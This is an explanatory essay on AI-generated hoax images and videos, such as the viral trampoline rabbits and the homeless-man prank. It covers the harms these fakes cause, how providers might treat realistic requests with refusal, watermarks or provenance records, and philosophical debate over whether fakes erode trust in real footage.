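# How generative models should treat benign but realistic hoaxes

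## What a benign hoax is and who can act on it

A benign realistic hoax is a lifelike image or video of a plausible event that never happened. People present it as real or easily mistake it for real, and it has no identifiable victim and does no obvious harm. Such hoaxes are older than computers, but almost anyone can now make one with an AI generator that turns a written description into an image or video. The best-known example shows rabbits on a trampoline.

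On 27 July 2025, a TikTok account named @rachelthecatlovers posted an eight-second AI-generated clip, made to look like grainy night footage, of rabbits exploring a garden trampoline and starting to bounce. The caption began "Just checked the home security cam" and tagged Ring, a maker of doorbell cameras. *Fact Check* (2025), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, counted 57 million views in a single day. After two days the clip had 148.8 million views and 18 million likes, according to *AI Bunnies Jumping on a Trampoline Video* in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes. PetaPixel's *People Are Falling for an AI Video of Bunnies Bouncing* (2025) reported more than 200 million views by 31 July, and the magazine Outside later put the count above 240 million.

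The clip has faults. Six rabbits start on the trampoline and five finish, because one merges into its neighbour in mid-jump, and another changes shape near the end. The rabbits' noses also reportedly sink into the trampoline as they sniff, but the reporter who wrote heise's *Bouncing rabbits on trampolines are AI-generated* could not tell whether they did, even on the tenth viewing. Many people missed all of this. The State of Maryland's guide to fake wildlife videos, *Is That Real?*, points out that viewers expect security-camera footage to have low resolution, so the clip's security-camera look made the faults easier to miss. An earlier, apparently genuine clip of a coyote on a trampoline also helped the hoax, because it gave anyone who had seen it some reason to think that animals do this.

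When viewers learned the truth, they mostly laughed at themselves, a little nervously. The comment "I'm getting scammed when I'm older" got over 923,000 likes in two days. Another user's admission that they had sent the rabbits to the family group chat got 2.3 million likes in a day. Young people worried publicly that falling for the clip made them old, and Axios called this reaction a trend in *AI slop is ruining all of our favorite places to scroll* (2025). The like counts show that many people recognised the experience, but not what share of viewers believed the clip.

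### Where the category begins and ends

A realistic picture becomes a hoax when somebody presents it as true or somebody takes it as true. A case from 2023 shows that this can happen without any change to the picture itself. Pablo Xavier, a construction worker in Chicago, used the image generator Midjourney to make four pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. He told BuzzFeed News that he "just thought it was funny", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. The pictures appeared on a Reddit forum devoted to Midjourney's output, where their origin was hard to mistake. Then Leonardo Alpuche, a content creator in Mexico who had no part in making them, tweeted one as a joke without saying where it came from. Hyperallergic's *AI-Generated “Dope Francis” Fools the Internet* estimates that hundreds of thousands of people believed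 it was real.

Nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered an online poll said an image of the Pope had fooled them, according to Mahadevan (2023), who directs a media-literacy project at the Poynter Institute and was fooled too. The share is rough because respondents chose whether to take part. Mahadevan's explanation is that nobody bothers to zoom in on the hands when so little is at stake, and that a picture without politics has no opposing camp eager to debunk it. A Reddit user quoted by Verdict called the image "just benign enough to be plausibly real". If that is right, harmlessness is part of what makes these pictures convincing.

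The Pope hoax fits the definition less well than the rabbit hoax because it depicted a real person, and some posters later cited his jacket as evidence of wasteful spending by the Church.

An AI-made clip can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them and its origin should be obvious. Users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, knew that its feed consisted of AI-made clips. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), a study of comments on the app, nevertheless found remarks such as "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real", though some of those commenters may have been joking.

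Several things resemble benign hoaxes but raise different questions. One is fiction, whose audience knows it is invented. A man in Egypt who gave his name as Omar makes AI wildlife clips full time, and he told Outside magazine that they are "hyper-real digital cinema", akin to found-footage horror films. He states on his Instagram profile that the footage is AI-generated, and he believes his viewers know. Perhaps most do, but people who choose to see a film know what they are watching, and a clip turns up in a feed without its maker's profile attached. The magazine's writer had liked a clip of a bear fleeing a Halloween decoration and passed it to friends before discovering that it was AI-made.

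Satire also depends on the audience seeing through it. In August 2026, a clip circulated of a young man riding an elephant off a ramp, captioned with a prediction that "Boomers" would believe it. The stunt is plainly impossible, and the joke is about people who fall for hoaxes. Novak (2026), in *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See*, suggests that people care about a viral video only if it is real. That would explain why someone with a charming but made-up clip is tempted not to say in the caption that it is made up.

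In fraud, the false belief is a means of taking someone's money. Fake evidence supports an accusation or a claim about the world: a picture of a carved stone, say, posted with the hint that somebody is hiding a discovery in Antarctica. A fake of a real person borrows a face or a voice, and so has a potential victim from the start. (The European Union's legal term "deep fake" is wider and covers invented events and places as well.)

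Researchers usually classify false material by what the people spreading it know and want. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), people who spread misinformation believe it, while people who spread disinformation know it is false and most often have a political or social aim. Hoaxes, scams and clickbait are a third group, whose makers mislead for money or some other gratification. The rabbit clip fits two of these categories, because whoever wrote the caption was perpetrating a hoax, while the person who forwarded the clip to the family chat was spreading misinformation.

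To decide what is benign, the same researchers count as harm only an objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society. A false belief or a passing fright does not count. They applied this test to 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026 and in which AI played a proven or suspected part. Sixty-six had little or no potential for harm, 19 of them because the topic was inconsequential. Fact-checkers pick claims that seem to matter, so trivial fakes are probably much more common overall than in this sample. The test sets a high bar for harm, and people who think it is wrong to mislead someone whatever the consequences will reject it. Some fakes that look trivial also injure people by accident.

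### Three kinds of request

The company that offers a generator, its provider, meets the hoax before it is a hoax, as a line of text. How much that line reveals varies, and three kinds of request cover most of the range:

- (a) A realistic scene with no stated purpose: "rabbits bouncing on a garden trampoline at night, photorealistic".
- (b) A scene styled as evidence: the same rabbits, "filmed by a fixed security camera, grainy, with a time stamp in the corner".
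- (c) A scene that the user says is meant to fool people for fun: the same rabbits again, "so I can convince my sister they were in our garden".

A provider can't know whether a plain scene is for a birthday card, a storyboard or nothing at all. A request for the evidence style gives it a little more information. Security footage is persuasive because nobody seems to have composed it. A user may ask for the look for that reason, or because they are making a horror film. Demand for the style is open and ordinary. *How to Make AI Bunnies on Trampoline Videos (Prompts & Tool)* (Morgan, 2025), written for the software company CyberLink, is a step-by-step tutorial on reproducing the rabbits, including the surveillance-camera look.

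A user who says an image is for a prank may get the same file as a user who doesn't state a purpose. A rule based on that disclosure therefore treats the candid user more strictly for the same picture.

### From prompt to viewer

A clip from October 2026 illustrates the later steps. It appears to show a large bull shark surfacing beside a dock in Cape Coral, Florida, while a dog barks. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced where the clip appeared and how each site marked it, but did not identify which generator produced it.

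Any such clip begins in much the same way, with someone typing a prompt and a model turning it into pixels. Many generators are diffusion models, which learn in training to remove random noise from captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, steering each step towards something that fits the prompt. A video model does this for the frames of a clip together. The provider can check the prompt before the model runs, and can check the output or add marks to the file afterwards. No provider can do this if the user runs a freely downloadable model at home.

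Providers handle too many requests for people to judge each one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image models, or about 5,000 every second. That figure covers only one company and excludes video. Nobody has published what share of these images are realistic or what share deceive anyone. If one image in a million became a hoax, there would be about 3,000 new hoaxes a week. A filter that wrongly blocked one request in a thousand would block about 3 million legitimate requests a week.

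The poster, next in the chain, is the person or organisation that publishes the file. An account named The Abyss Archives posted the shark on Instagram and Facebook on 12 October and on TikTok a day later. The picture showed a file number, a date, a time of 02:14:11, map coordinates and the words "Dock Cam". The caption added some facts. Cape Coral has some 400 miles of canals, and bull sharks enter those that connect to open water, although the ones a visiting family caught from a dock there in 2024 looked much smaller. The question "Would you let your kids off that dock?" followed. Of everyone in the chain, the poster is best placed to prevent a false belief, because the poster knows both what the file is and what the caption implies.

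The platform, meaning the social network or video site, can check the file for marks, run detection software, attach a notice, show the clip to fewer people or remove it. The shark clip carried an AI notice on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. On TikTok and Facebook, the account had declared the clip as AI content. On Instagram, Meta, the site's owner, added the notice, and viewers had to open a menu and select "about this reel" to find it. The time stamp, by contrast, was on the screen throughout.

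Platforms also decide which content to reward. Their ranking systems favor clips that get attention of any kind, and Axios notes that this includes replays by people looking for signs of AI.

The viewer comes last and has the least information. In Michigan Public's *AI video slop is everywhere* (2025), the media-literacy author Mike Caulfield recommends looking at the account and the comments, and the investigator Kolina Koltai says that AI accounts commonly say so in their profile description. This advice would have worked for the rabbit clip, because the account's page had other clips of the same kind. But following it takes effort, and the viewer has no particular reason to be suspicious. A viewer who shares a hoax also becomes a poster, and can write a new caption that leaves out the original disclosure, as happened with the Pope hoax.

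The provider sees the prompt and the picture but not the caption, while the platform sees the caption but usually not the prompt. Intent is hard to judge even from the picture and caption together. In *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) collected 9,576 posts with AI-generated images from X and Reddit, split equally between humour or satire, art, and misinformation, and tested how well software could tell them apart. The best system was right 71.6% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Systems that used only the image or only the text did worse. Newer models may well improve on this, but the provider still won't have the caption when the image is generated, because it is written afterwards.

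### Four treatments

A provider that receives one of the three requests can do four things with it.

The provider can refuse by blocking the prompt or withholding the finished output. The user then can't get the picture from that provider, even for a harmless use such as a birthday card.

A model can produce the picture with a visible watermark, a mark in the image itself, such as a logo in the corner. Snopes, another fact-checking site, found no generator's watermark on the rabbit clip, according to Boing Boing (2025).

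The model can produce the picture with a hidden watermark or a provenance record. A hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the pixels or sound that people do not notice but software can read. A provenance record describes how, when and with what tool someone made and edited a file. C2PA, an open technical standard, sets out how to attach such records with a digital signature, and users see them as Content Credentials. The record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot does not include it, and platforms routinely strip it too, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio*. Among the 112 British items, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found 18 with a watermark from Google's Gemini, and in 13 of those only SynthID's detector could reveal it.

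Or it can produce the picture freely, with no mark of any kind.

Providers can combine these measures. OpenAI checks prompts and images for its Images 2.5 model, then adds C2PA data and an invisible watermark to the output. A label is a separate notice to viewers, from the poster or the platform, that AI made or altered the content. Ordinary viewers learn nothing from a hidden mark until software reads it and a platform labels the content.

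## How harmless fakes cause unintended harm

A fake picture usually does damage only when somebody believes it and acts on it. For this reason, *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-made images that people took as evidence, argues that realism alone does not explain the risk. The risk depends more on the role someone gives the picture and the decision it affects. For example, someone who sees a picture of a flooded street in a news feed may leave home because of it, while the same picture in a storyboard is an illustration.

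Wu and colleagues say that harm also depends on how authoritative the sender seems, how fast the picture spreads and what people check before they act. Even a visibly flawed picture can cause a harmful mistake if it appears somewhere people trust, which is why an image generator that Google briefly put in Google Earth caused concern. Wu and colleagues offer all this as a way to think about cases. They do not calculate a risk score, because public sources lack comparable data on how many people see such pictures and what happens next.

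Some fakes are alarming from the start. In May 2023, an AI-made picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. Officials denied that anything had happened. Wu and colleagues report that share prices dipped briefly at about the same time, but they don't say the picture caused the dip. The picture didn't need a misleading caption, because anyone who took it for a photograph already believed there was an emergency. Most of the cases below began with something milder.

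### A stranger in the house

In autumn 2025, TikTok users started using AI to make pictures of a homeless man inside their homes. They sent the pictures to parents, partners or roommates, who thought a stranger had got in. They used ordinary consumer products, including Google's Gemini and the AI Replace feature in the photo editor MyEdit.

The OECD runs an online monitor that collects press reports about AI incidents. Its entry on the prank, *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings*, lists more than 30 articles. Police in Poole, England, had issued a warning by 8 October, after an emergency response there. Reports of false 911 calls followed from Westchester on 10 October and from Salem on 14 October. One American headline quoted police as telling pranksters, "Your parents are calling us".

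Chinese media were reporting the same prank by 19 October. A woman in Anhui province sent her husband an AI-generated picture of this kind, and he believed it and called the police, who responded. Some people in China described the prank as an "emotional test" of a husband. The police warned that it could bring legal liability, according to press reports in the OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China*.

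The man in the picture need not be doing anything threatening. He is frightening because the recipient recognises the sofa he is on. If the recipient believes the picture is real, they are right to call the police. The sender means to explain the joke a few minutes later, but the recipient may already have called by then.

The severity of the harm is less clear. The OECD's summary of the American and British cases mentions no physical injury. Its monitor uses software to classify articles, and the software labelled some reports of the same prank as incidents in which harm had occurred, others as hazards that might lead to harm, and a few as background. The difference was largely in whether wasted police time counted as harm. Under the test that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied to British fakes, a parent's passing fright would not count as harm, but sending a patrol car to a house with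 no intruder probably would, because the car is then unavailable to anyone else.

### What wildlife clips teach

The worry about fake clips like the one of rabbits on a trampoline is that people who see enough of them will get wrong ideas about animals, and that real animals will suffer as a result. This harm would be slower and more diffuse than that of a hoax that makes people call the police.

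Much of the press coverage goes back to one paper, *Threats to conservation from artificial-intelligence-generated wildlife images and videos* (2025). José Guerrero-Casado, a zoologist at the University of Córdoba in Spain, and four colleagues published it in Conservation Biology. They argue that such clips mislead people about how rare an animal is, how it behaves and where it lives, as New Atlas' *Bunnies on a trampoline?* explains. One of their examples, a fake video of a leopard that enters a backyard and flees from a house cat, got over a million likes and more than 15,000 shares.

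Those numbers measure how widely the clip spread, not what viewers learned from it. In The Wildlife Society's *Q&A*, Guerrero-Casado describes the effects only as possibilities. Clips of wild animals behaving like pets can increase demand for those animals and so feed illegal trade. Clips of wolves or bears attacking livestock, often made to look like low-quality security footage, may lead people to call for the predators to be killed.

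Zimmer's *AI-Generated Animals Are Distancing Us From Nature* reports a then-unpublished survey of about 1,000 Spanish schoolchildren, many of whom did not know that zebras and tigers are not native to Spain. The survey suggests that children would be easy to mislead, but it does not show that AI clips misled them, because children may have known just as little before the clips existed.

The documented effects mostly concern false sightings. Mongabay's *Wildlife attacks and strange animal behavior fake images spark conservation concerns* (2026) describes a video of a lioness running along a main road in Djibouti, where lions are extinct. Houssein Rayaleh, who heads the conservation group Djibouti Nature, was excited enough to forward it to the Cat Specialist Group of the IUCN, the global conservation authority. The group's co-chair recognised it as fake from the animal's odd movements and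 anatomy. By then government officials were asking Rayaleh whether the video was real. In Bavdhan, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, fake photographs of a leopard panicked residents, and the forestry department issued a warning. Such fakes also take up the time of officials who have to look for the animal.

False records have reached scientific databases too. Birdwatchers upload photographs to public sites such as iNaturalist, and researchers use the records to study where species live. OECD's *AI-Enhanced Bird Photos Undermine Scientific Research* (2026) reports that scientists have found hundreds of AI-made or AI-altered bird pictures on major sites of this kind, some of which produced false sightings. One supposed first record of a bird for a whole country was a photo retouched with AI, according to *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), from the Chinese popular-science outlet 果壳. The article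 describes how a photographer who almost has a good picture can be innocently tempted to ask AI to tidy it up. But a tool that sharpens a blurred bird has to invent the missing detail, and experts rely on that kind of detail to identify species.

These bird records are the clearest evidence that well-meant images have corrupted something people rely on. However, "hundreds" is only the number that scientists caught, and the OECD gives no total to compare it with.

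Evidence of injury to people or animals is much weaker. Rayaleh fears that farmers frightened by the lioness will attack leopards and hyenas, but Mongabay found it unclear whether anyone anywhere had persecuted animals because of a fake video. OECD's *AI-Generated Animal Images Cause Harm to Wildlife and Humans* asserts that misleading pictures have already led to injuries, but software wrote that summary, and it names neither a place nor an injured person. The conservationists in CNA's *'People could get hurt': Conservationists decry AI wildlife visuals* (2026) are more careful and describe injury as a possibility.

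The State of Maryland goes further in its guide to fake wildlife videos, which opens with the trampoline rabbits and warns that a misleading animal video could lead to loss of life. Its example is a grizzly bear licking a kitten. Someone who thinks bears are gentle may walk up to one. It is hard to see a similar danger in the rabbit video, since a person who believes that rabbits enjoy trampolines is mistaken but no less safe.

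The closest measurements come from studies of real footage. *Framing of visual content shown on popular social media*, a 2021 study of videos about scavenging birds, found that most of the videos contained no clear evidence of an attack on livestock, although their framing implied one. It concludes that such framing could make viewers less tolerant of the birds. If so, a misleading description can reduce tolerance even when the footage is real.

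Clarke, Reuter and colleagues (2019), in *A viral video and pet lemurs on Twitter*, studied what people wrote about pet lemurs in connection with a video that reached at least 20 million people within weeks. They thought such videos could make more people want a lemur, but judged the direct threat to wild lemurs very low because pet lemurs in the United States and Britain come from animals bred in captivity. By contrast, traders illegally take most pet-shop slow lorises, another kind of small primate, from the wild. Whether a cute clip endangers a species therefore depends partly on where pets of that species come from, which neither the clip's maker nor the company behind the generator is likely to know.

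*Context Matters* compares reactions to two Facebook videos of a Barbary macaque, one in a humanised setting and one in a natural setting with tourists. It suggests that the humanised setting may weaken the link between people's environmental values and their attitudes to conservation. Because the study used only two videos, any other difference between them could explain the result.

Humanised animals have long been part of children's culture, and *Animals on Screen*, a study of Australian preschool television, does not treat them as a problem in themselves. Their effect probably depends on their form and the story they appear in. According to Zimmer, research on children's books suggests that animal characters can increase children's empathy with animals but can also make them think animals are more human than they are. A sociologist she interviewed speculates that a cuddly AI polar bear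 might similarly win sympathy for an endangered species, but worries more about people seeking out real bears to cuddle.

### Clips that send people somewhere

False footage can also influence where people travel. Mongabay reports that some ecotourism and safari operators promote their tours with AI-altered pictures, and the lioness video reached Rayaleh through a local ecotourism guide. A wildlife photographer told the site that a viral clip of a tiger sniffing a tourist gives a false impression of such encounters, which can be dangerous for both people and tigers.

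An image of an invented place could mislead people if it is presented as real. An AI-generated picture of a waterfall that doesn't exist is harmless on the cover of a novel. If someone posts the same picture with directions, a viewer may spend a day and pay for travel trying to find the waterfall.

### Clips that get a new caption

On 20 November 2026, a TikTok account posted a video of huge waves washing over a beachfront. It carried TikTok's notice "Contains AI-generated media". Three days later, an account called BNS Media reposted the video on Threads with its own logo and text on top. BNS Media wrote in the caption that the waves were hitting Gordon's Bay in South Africa and might flood coastal properties.

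Lead Stories found no news reports of such waves. The video also had obvious faults, including cars on top of what looked like houses and a beachfront full of vehicles but no people. But a spring tide had threatened property and vehicles at Gordon's Bay in September 2023, so a resident who remembered it had some reason to believe the caption. Lead Stories does not report that anyone moved a car or left home because of the video.

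A clip can lose its label without becoming dangerous. In March 2026, an Instagram account that posts about AI published a video of a cargo ship disappearing under a giant wave, with an AI label and a caption saying the footage was AI-generated. In October, someone posted the clip on X, saying they could not understand how people had crossed this ocean "with medieval technology". Viewers may well have thought the ship was real, as Lead Stories explained when it debunked the clip. But the new caption named no ship or date and gave viewers no reason to act. At Gordon's Bay, by contrast, the caption told residents of a real town that the sea was coming in.

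AI-generated animal clips have also fooled many viewers, even when the originals were labelled. A video of a blue whale nursing its calf first appeared in May 2026, with an AI platform's watermark, on the account of a self-described "AI creator" who had posted hundreds of artificial sea animals. Other people spread it with captions in several languages, and many viewers believed it, although marine biologists called it absurd, according to *网传蓝鲸水下哺乳视频系AI生成* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 第一现场. A sentimental clip of a polar bear returning with her cubs to visit the man who once rescued her had an AI label on 21 October, but within days it had fooled a large audience, according to *北极熊报恩AI视频骗了好多人* (2026) from the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网.

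The makers of all four clips, or at least the earliest known posters, had disclosed that the clips were fake, but the disclosure did not reliably reach later viewers. Even when it does, it may not be enough. Wu and colleagues cite a case in which the authorities detained the publisher of a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the video was labelled.

### What a provider could have foreseen

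A provider could have recognized the risk in a request for a picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, because it combines a real building with an emergency. Wu and colleagues recommend that providers look more closely at requests for crisis scenes, identity cards, corporate notices, medical scans and pictures of real people. They want safety reviews to focus on requests that could support a serious deception, so that creative and educational uses remain practical.

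The clip of beachfront waves would fall under crisis scenes. A provider could have foreseen that someone might pass it off as a real flood, but not that the flood would be placed in Gordon's Bay, unless the user mentioned the town. A director planning a disaster film would make much the same request.

In the summer of 2025, a request to add a ragged stranger to a photo of a living room would have looked odd but harmless. By mid-October, after police in two countries had warned about the homeless man prank, a provider had good reason to recognise such a request. A rule against adding intruders to photos of real rooms would then have stopped many of the pranks, but it would also have blocked requests from some students making horror films. Providers therefore have to keep reviewing which requests are harmless as people find new uses for the results.

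The retouched bird photos are the hardest case for any check on prompts, because nothing in the request shows that the picture will become a scientific record. The user starts with a real photograph of a bird and asks the model to improve it, perhaps to hang on a wall.

Following the review's emphasis on decisions, a provider can apply a rough test by asking what a viewer who believed the picture would do next. Someone who believes the rabbit clip might forward it to family or go and look at their own trampoline, while someone who believes a clip of a leopard in their street will keep the children indoors and call the authorities. The test distinguishes the two clips even though they are equally realistic and both show an animal where people do not expect one. It fails when the viewer's response depends on a caption that nobody has written yet.

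Developers can also restrict how people present generated content, rather than what they generate. *Generating the Wild* (2026) describes a system that makes artificial wildlife videos to help train software that recognises individual animals. Its developers foresee that people could use such videos to fake sightings. They say that any model they release will come with usage guidelines that forbid presenting the videos as real footage from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. This rule allows legitimate uses and forbids the harmful act, but it relies on users to obey it.

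A provider cannot use these cases to estimate how often a harmless fake turns harmful. Wu and colleagues note that case reports do not measure frequency and seldom establish which generator made a picture. Many of the more than 30 articles about the homeless-man prank cover the same few emergency calls, so counting articles would overstate the number of emergencies. But a father who searched the house himself and never called the police would not appear in any article. Press reports, like fact-checks, also overrepresent harmful fakes. To estimate the risk, someone would need to sample realistic pictures when they are generated and follow what happens to them, including the great majority that nobody writes about.

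## Whether many harmless fakes weaken trust in real footage

A fake clip of bouncing rabbits may do some damage even if it sends nobody to the police. Everyone who learns that it was fake has a little more reason to doubt the next clip. One such discovery hardly matters, but people now make a great many, and they may eventually doubt footage of a real flood or assault.

The arithmetic behind this worry is short. Suppose that a share f of the realistic clips in someone's feed is fake, and that the viewer catches a share d of the fakes. Suppose also that the viewer never mistakes a real clip for a fake. The chance that a clip which passes the viewer's inspection is real is then:

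(1 − f) / ((1 − f) + f(1 − d))

The inputs in this example are invented to show how the share of fakes affects how much a viewer can trust a clip. A viewer watches 1,000 clips, 300 of them fake, and catches half the fakes. The viewer rejects those 150 and accepts the other 850, of which 700, or 82%, are real. If only 1% of the clips are fake, 99.5% of the accepted clips are real, and if half are fake, 67% are. A viewer who wants to be 90% sure before believing a clip has to stop believing clips once fakes make up more than about 18% of the feed.

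Nobody knows the true share of fakes, but researchers have measured how well people spot them. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort pictures, 20 at a time, into real photographs and images made with Midjourney. He had picked difficult examples. On average people were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and they improved little when they tried again. Suppose they did equally well with real and fake pictures. A picture that looked real to them would then be at least 90% likely to be real only if fakes made up no more than about 12% of what they saw. For a viewer who caught nine fakes in ten and never mistook a real picture for a fake, the limit would be about 53%. The same share of fakes therefore weakens trust much more when people are bad at spotting them.

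Viewers may not notice how bad they are at telling fake videos from real ones. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on the effects of deepfakes, cites evidence that people overestimate this ability. Overconfident viewers will keep trusting clips for longer than they should.

The formula also treats all the clips in a feed as one group. In practice, fake rabbit videos raise the share of fakes among funny animal videos, but not necessarily among footage from a news agency. Harmless fakes do serious collective harm only if learning to doubt animal videos makes people doubt recordings that matter. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

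### A cost that no single maker bears

The account that posted the rabbits got all the attention. If the clip made real footage less believable, the harm fell on other people, perhaps a tenant whose landlord dismisses a genuine video of a leaking ceiling, or a witness whose phone footage a jury distrusts. They could not trace the harm to a particular fake, because no single fake caused it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Exhaust fumes are the textbook case, because the driver gets the whole benefit of the trip but breathes very little of the smoke.

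It is hard to say what, if anything, the maker of one harmless fake does wrong. Suppose 100,000 of a million realistic clips are fake and viewers catch half the fakes. One more fake then lowers the chance that an accepted clip is real by about half a millionth, which no viewer could notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly worsens the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one press, but together the presses cause agony, and most people think the torturers do wrong.

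The torturers' buttons only cause pain, while the rabbits delighted millions of people, so a driver is a fairer comparison. Most people accept small contributions to a shared harm when they bring a real benefit, and governments usually regulate all drivers rather than blame one.

The harm may also come all at once. Suppose viewers trust clips until fakes pass 18% of the total and then stop. Only the fake that crosses the threshold does harm, but that harm is enormous, and nobody can know in advance which fake it will be. A maker who cares about consequences then has to treat each fake as a small chance of a large harm.

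A provider can't argue that one clip changes nothing, because its rules apply to far more than one clip. A single rule at OpenAI governs billions of images a week. The company could reply that refusing would remove few fakes from the world, since people would use another generator instead. That may be true, but it concerns how well refusal works and doesn't make the company's own contribution small.

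### What people use recordings for

The best-known account of what people would lose if they trusted real footage less is the philosopher Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, and the paper argues that recordings help keep those others honest.

A recording sometimes corrects a false statement directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then a tape emerged on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. Rini thinks an indirect effect matters more. People who describe a public event know that a camera may have been running, so they have a reason to be careful and truthful even if nobody ever checks. She limits this claim to public events because most people don't expect to be recorded at home.

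Rini mainly fears that people will stop believing real recordings. She expects a series of public disputes in which someone produces a damning tape, the accused calls it a deepfake, and nobody can settle the matter to most people's satisfaction. After enough of these disputes, people will treat a recording like any other testimony and trust it only as much as they trust whoever supplied it. The threat of being caught on tape will then weaken too. Her footnotes include an early example from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo appeared in a video in late 2018 after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Opponents called the video a deepfake. It was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

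Rini argues that generated recordings differ from the Photoshopped images society had coped with for decades, because moving recordings grip people more than still pictures do and because a generator can respond to a challenge. Someone who doubts a photograph can ask for another from a different angle, which forgers once found hard to produce. Later technology supports her second point. Wu and colleagues describe Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image model that can keep five characters consistent from one picture to the next, and warn that agreement between such pictures is weak corroboration.

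Rini was writing about politicians, and the rabbit hoax put nobody's career at risk, so the connection is indirect. The hoax imitated security camera footage, and security cameras are among the recorders that Rini says people expect to find around them in a city. A viewer who has been fooled by three fake "home security" clips may be more likely to believe a burglar who says that a fourth, real clip is fake.

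Don Fallis, another philosopher, explains the loss in terms of probability in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He uses Brian Skyrms's idea that a signal carries information to the extent that it changes how probable things are. Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry because they make it more likely that a video of an event will exist even when the event never happened.

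An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that a leopard walked down the street last night. If one did, there is a 50% chance that somebody will post footage of it. If none did, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody will post a convincing fake. After seeing a clip, the resident should be 98% sure that there was a leopard. If AI generators raise the chance of a convincing fake to 5%, the same clip should leave the resident only 53% sure.

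In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis predicted that if fakes became cheap and easy to make, photographs and videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". The leopard clip is still stronger evidence than that. It raises the resident's estimate of the chance that a leopard is nearby from 10% to 53%, which is enough reason to keep the children indoors.

Some philosophers think that fakes can stop people from gaining knowledge from video, even when most videos are real. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares online video to a standard puzzle about a driver in a district full of barn façades. The driver happens to look at the only real barn and correctly believes it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows this, because the belief is true by luck. People who watched the clip of a coyote on a trampoline may have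 been in the same position. If the clip is genuine, their belief was true, but many of them would have believed the fake rabbit clip just as readily.

### The case that the fears are exaggerated

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, disputes Rini's assumption that watching a video is like seeing the event, with no need to trust anyone. He says viewers have always had to trust the people who make cameras, edit footage and write captions. In his view, recordings are reliable because there are social rules about how to do these things and penalties for breaking them. He borrows the point from the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital editing made photographs easy to fake without making news photographs worthless, because in the news business faking "is unprofessional, and is punished".

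If that is right, deceptive fakes weaken a practice that some people were already abusing with misleading edits and false captions. They make recordings gradually less reliable, and Habgood-Coote doesn't think that watching a recording suddenly goes from being like seeing an event to being like hearing about it secondhand.

He supports this with history. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Late nineteenth-century newspapers routinely altered the pictures they printed. In the 1880s journalists used "fake" as a neutral word for a technique, but by the end of the 1890s it was an insult. Reporters, and then press photographers, had built a professional identity around getting facts right, and they shamed colleagues who did not. Americans could also buy trick postcards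 that probably fooled nobody, including one of a hunter shooting elephant-sized rabbits in Iowa.

Part of Habgood-Coote's argument is out of date. He wrote that convincing deepfakes needed large sets of images, powerful computers and skilled impersonators, and that most existing ones looked terrible. Since then, a CyberLink tutorial has shown how to make the rabbit video from typed instructions. His argument about rules still holds, because Lopes never claimed that faking was difficult. But it depends on someone punishing people who break the rules. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, whereas TikTok users rewarded the rabbit account with likes.

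Trust recovered among people who answered to editors and had reputations to lose, so the history doesn't show that society as a whole will adapt. Trust may recover among such people again, while clips from strangers become much less credible. Habgood-Coote also assumes that a person breaks the rules by making a false video and spreading it as real. On that view, someone who makes the rabbit video for a storyboard has done nothing wrong, and whoever captioned it as security-camera footage is at fault.

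Other replies question how much harm false videos do, even if they become more common. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) apply to deepfakes a theory that biologists developed for animal signals. They accept that deepfakes may produce more false alarms but argue that the threat to knowledge could still be negligible.

### Early experiments on doubt and denial

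*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) describes one of the first large experiments on whether deepfakes cause doubt. Vaccari and Chadwick showed a representative sample of 2,005 people in the United Kingdom versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. They found that the deepfake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them, and that this uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

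The experiment is better evidence about uncertainty than about trust. The researchers controlled which version of the video each person saw, but not who came away uncertain, and people who already distrusted social media may have been quicker to feel unsure. The clip was also a political fake made to warn the public about fakes, which is very different from a funny animal video.

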